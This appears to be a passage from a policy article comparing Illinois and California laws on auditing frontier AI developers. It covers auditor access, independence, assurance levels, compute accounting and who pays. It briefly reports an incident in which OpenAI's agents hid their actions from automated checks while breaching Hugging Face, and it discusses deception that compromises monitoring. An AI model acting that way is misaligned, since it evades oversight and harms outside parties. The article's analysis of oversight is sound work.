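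The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, but the duty to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours is in another section. An auditor would check the company's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether the company had reported every incident.

OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this law. Two of the four kinds of critical incident involve death or bodily injury, and a third involves harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. This fourth kind could apply, because OpenAI's agents often hid their actions from automated checks and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach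 didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### What the Illinois auditor can see

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The law doesn't mention logs, so an auditor who wants agents' transcripts has to show that they are reasonably necessary. This should be easy if the company promises in its framework to monitor agents inside the company, since the auditor can't tell whether staff responded to alerts without seeing the alerts. It will be harder if the framework doesn't mention monitoring. The law also sets no minimum period for keeping logs, whereas the EU's AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems.

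To protect trade secrets and security, companies may require auditors to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. The investigators at OpenAI also worked on site, but they could run software on the transcripts. An auditor who can only read documents in a closed room, without taking notes, would struggle to check a statistic or defend her findings later.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow.

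The law lets these two authorities see the report on request, but "with redactions". However, another provision exempts any unredacted version they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected them to have the full report at times. The auditor could reassure readers by saying whether the redactions hide anything important, as the investigators at OpenAI did, but the law doesn't require this.

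Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million mark. A company that expected a damaging report might prefer to skip the audit and pay the penalty, though doing so would also attract attention from the attorney general, customers and the press.

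### Who may audit in Illinois

The company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The law doesn't require the auditor to be licensed or accredited.

Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. It bars auditors who recently sold related services to the platform and limits how many consecutive years they can audit it.

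The ban also seems to apply to the audit firm, not its staff. The report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, but the law doesn't say that someone who owns shares in the developer must step aside. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They consider a total ban impractical because so many experts own shares in frontier developers.

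### California's two laws

The first California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The law applies to all kinds of AI, not just frontier models.

To register, an auditor must list the standards she uses and explain the basis for any claims she makes about her methods' accuracy. An auditor who has never measured her detection rate can meet this requirement by making no such claims. The law doesn't require the state to test applicants, and the register must include a notice that inclusion isn't an endorsement. The state can remove an auditor for breaking the rules.

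Registered auditors don't gain any right of access. But their reports must disclose material gaps in the evidence or access they had, so if a company withholds its logs, this should at least appear in the report. However, the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years, which could preserve extracts from logs that the company has since deleted.

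Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They can accept a job there the day after the audit ends, although an earlier draft of the law would have made them wait 12 months. The final law requires a waiting period only for people moving from the company to the auditor, whereas Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

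The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary higher tier. The state can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if it shows expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit their proposed tests and methods. Once designated, they report each year on their methods and changes to their funding, but not on what they found at particular companies. The companies they assess can pay them at market rates.

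An earlier draft defined a covered audit partly as an audit "of an AI system or model", according to the California Assembly's *SB 813*. The final law uses AB 1405's definition, which covers the controls around a system. Designated organisations could still test models, but neither law requires companies to let them.

Companies may nevertheless want an audit because it could affect lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a company's audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq (2026) says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but that the exact meaning of this wording is unclear. An audit could also hurt the company if the auditor had warned of the fault that later caused the harm. Companies may therefore prefer narrow audits that are unlikely to uncover anything serious.

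On 18 September, nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register later than that or on the same date, since Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline. The order also gave the state agency until 16 November 2026 to work with national experts on recommendations about four ideas:

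- placing verification organisations inside frontier developers;
- having them verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified;
- extending incident reports to cover loss of control over a model.

The first two would give the new auditors something to do even if no company volunteers. For now, the three state laws compare as follows:

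| Law | Does it require an audit? | What the auditor examines | Right to logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Documents and controls, and models if a claim depends on them | Only where "reasonably necessary" |
| California, AB 1405 | No | Controls, processes and systems needed to comply with state law | None, but the report must disclose gaps |
| California, SB 813 | No | Risks of AI systems, if a company agrees | None |

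### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose a much more thorough audit in their January 2026 paper. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research or other organisations that assess AI models, so they know the practical problems but could also benefit from more demand for audits.

Their audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Illinois, by contrast, covers only catastrophes. They also want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

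- The auditor examines a well-behaved public product but not a riskier internal model. At OpenAI, for example, most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request may still help someone who splits it into harmless-looking steps across several accounts.
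- The public product is secure, but a thief could copy the model from the company's research servers and run it without any safeguards.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors would examine the company's models, its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions. An Illinois auditor could examine many of the same things if the framework, which the company itself writes, covered them in detail.

### The four assurance levels

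Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much time and access the auditor gets. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Intentional concealment; systems the company didn't disclose |
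| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
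| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; surprise inspections of facilities | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks querying a model and report that she found no evidence it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She would have to take the company's word that customers use the same model. At AAL-2, she would verify that herself and repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it had reported the results honestly.

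The logs at these levels mainly cover training, testing and computing power. They wouldn't necessarily include each answer the model gave or each action an agent took. An auditor investigating an incident like the Hugging Face breach would also need to ask for transcripts.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Illinois doesn't require auditors to state a level, so a finding that a company "substantially complied" could be based on three weeks of reading or six months of tests. The audit report must describe the methods and information used, which should help careful readers tell the difference. An Illinois audit can't fully reach AAL-3 while the company pays for it, because AAL-3 requires someone else to pay.

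### Finding systems that the company didn't disclose

An auditor can check a random sample of the logs, but this won't reveal a secret model whose logs the company has left out. Brundage and colleagues propose looking for such models through compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with what it says it used.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI chips continuously for 90 days. This gives it 216 million chip-hours. Its records account for 190 million hours of training, experiments and customer use, so 26 million are missing. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing hours could have supplied:

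26,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a little over a third of the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model in Illinois. The company couldn't have trained such a model from scratch in the missing hours, but it could have modified an existing one, for example by removing its safeguards.

The missing hours might also be due to broken chips or poor record-keeping. The method can also miss a secret training run, because a dishonest company could label it as customer use or run it on rented chips that the auditor doesn't know about. To detect this, the auditor would need outside evidence, such as purchase records and electricity bills. Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting is technically hard and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust the company's figures.

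Employees may be a better source. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels and even rewards for whistleblowers. Illinois law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to the auditor. Other laws might protect an engineer who told the auditor about a secret model, but extending the Illinois law to cover such reports would be a simple improvement.

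Companies could also refuse to hand over records. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company has no good reason for refusing, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

### How far current audits go

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in current practice. They thought AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it.

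The two outside reviews at OpenAI that summer went deeper than AAL-1 in some ways, since the reviewers saw internal records that an AAL-1 auditor normally wouldn't. But they were closer to detailed studies of one problem than to audits of a company, and neither lasted more than a few weeks. An AAL-2 audit takes months and examines the company's practices more broadly.

Most outside assessments still test what a model can do, and sometimes how it tends to behave. Few verify a company's claims about its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have worked with them less consistently. A legal duty to undergo audits would probably make the most difference at the companies that have volunteered least.

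### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for licensed private regulators. In their model, the government chooses the results it wants, licenses private organisations to achieve them, and requires companies to buy oversight from one of these organisations. The main argument is that private specialists can hire experts and change their methods faster than a government agency. Competition also gives the organisations a reason to develop better tests.

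California's SB 813 follows part of this idea. It provides for approving the private verifiers but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

A serious objection is that verifiers may compete by being lenient, much as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. US regulators had officially recognised several of these agencies, so a licence alone doesn't prevent leniency.

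Supporters can reply that a verifier that approves a dangerous model will lose its reputation and its licence. California must set procedures for withdrawing a designation over conflicts of interest or poor standards. But because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could work for years before anyone noticed. The threat would be more credible if the state regularly inspected verifiers' work, as US regulators do in financial auditing.

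Brundage and colleagues think that banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough to prevent leniency. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees can threaten the firm's independence. A firm that audits only frontier developers would need ten clients paying equal fees to stay within 10 percent, or seven to stay within 15. There may not be enough large frontier developers for even one such firm.

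There are several alternatives:

- **A common fund.** Companies pay into a fund, and a regulator pays the auditors from it. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so it could collect audit fees the same way. Ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would cost $10 million, or at most 0.2 percent of the ten companies' combined revenue.
- **Public assignment.** A regulator decides who audits each company, so a lenient auditor can't win clients by being lenient.
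- **Insurers.** An insurer that would have to pay for an accident wants an accurate estimate of the risk. But it has less reason to care about damage above the policy's limit, which could be most of the damage in a catastrophe. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks.
- **State auditors.** Government staff don't depend on the company's fees, but the government has to recruit scarce experts and protect them from political pressure.

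Brundage and colleagues don't choose between payment models because there is little evidence on which works best. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors were randomly assigned to factories and received fixed fees from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors whom factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

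The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If the money came from a common fund but companies still picked their auditors, a strict auditor could lose clients. If a regulator picked the auditor and set the fee, the source of the money would matter much less.

### Whether there are enough auditors

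Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Their approximate figures from January 2026 were:

| Organisation | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 21 to 50 | Nonprofit |
| Apollo Research | 15 to 20 | Nonprofit |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year from the government |

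The US government's equivalent of the British institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. Outside government, funding comes mostly from philanthropy and the AI companies themselves.

If ten developers each needed six auditors for six months, the work would take 30 person-years annually. That is more than Apollo's entire staff could do, but a manageable share of the whole field's capacity. Accounting and law firms could do much of the work on documents and controls, and security firms could test defenses against break-ins, leaving the specialists free to test models. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest ones if every developer wanted them. Auditors have about a year and a half to prepare between the signing of Illinois's law and the start date.

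Specialists also have to agree on standards for their work. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to develop them. The first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the results. Shared standards make it harder for a company to find an auditor who will accept less access, but only if most auditors insist on them.

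Embedded assessors, who work inside a company for long periods, would need still more people. Placing two at each of ten companies would require 20 full-time specialists. But they could learn of a decision to release a model in time to object, whereas a yearly auditor might read about it ten months later. They could also request logs before the company deleted them.

Assessors who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see things the way the company does. Rotating them every year or so would help but would require even more specialists. Their contracts can also restrict what they publish, as happened in the OpenAI pilot. If California places verifiers inside frontier developers, it should let the verifiers report directly to the state and bar companies from removing them without the state's consent.
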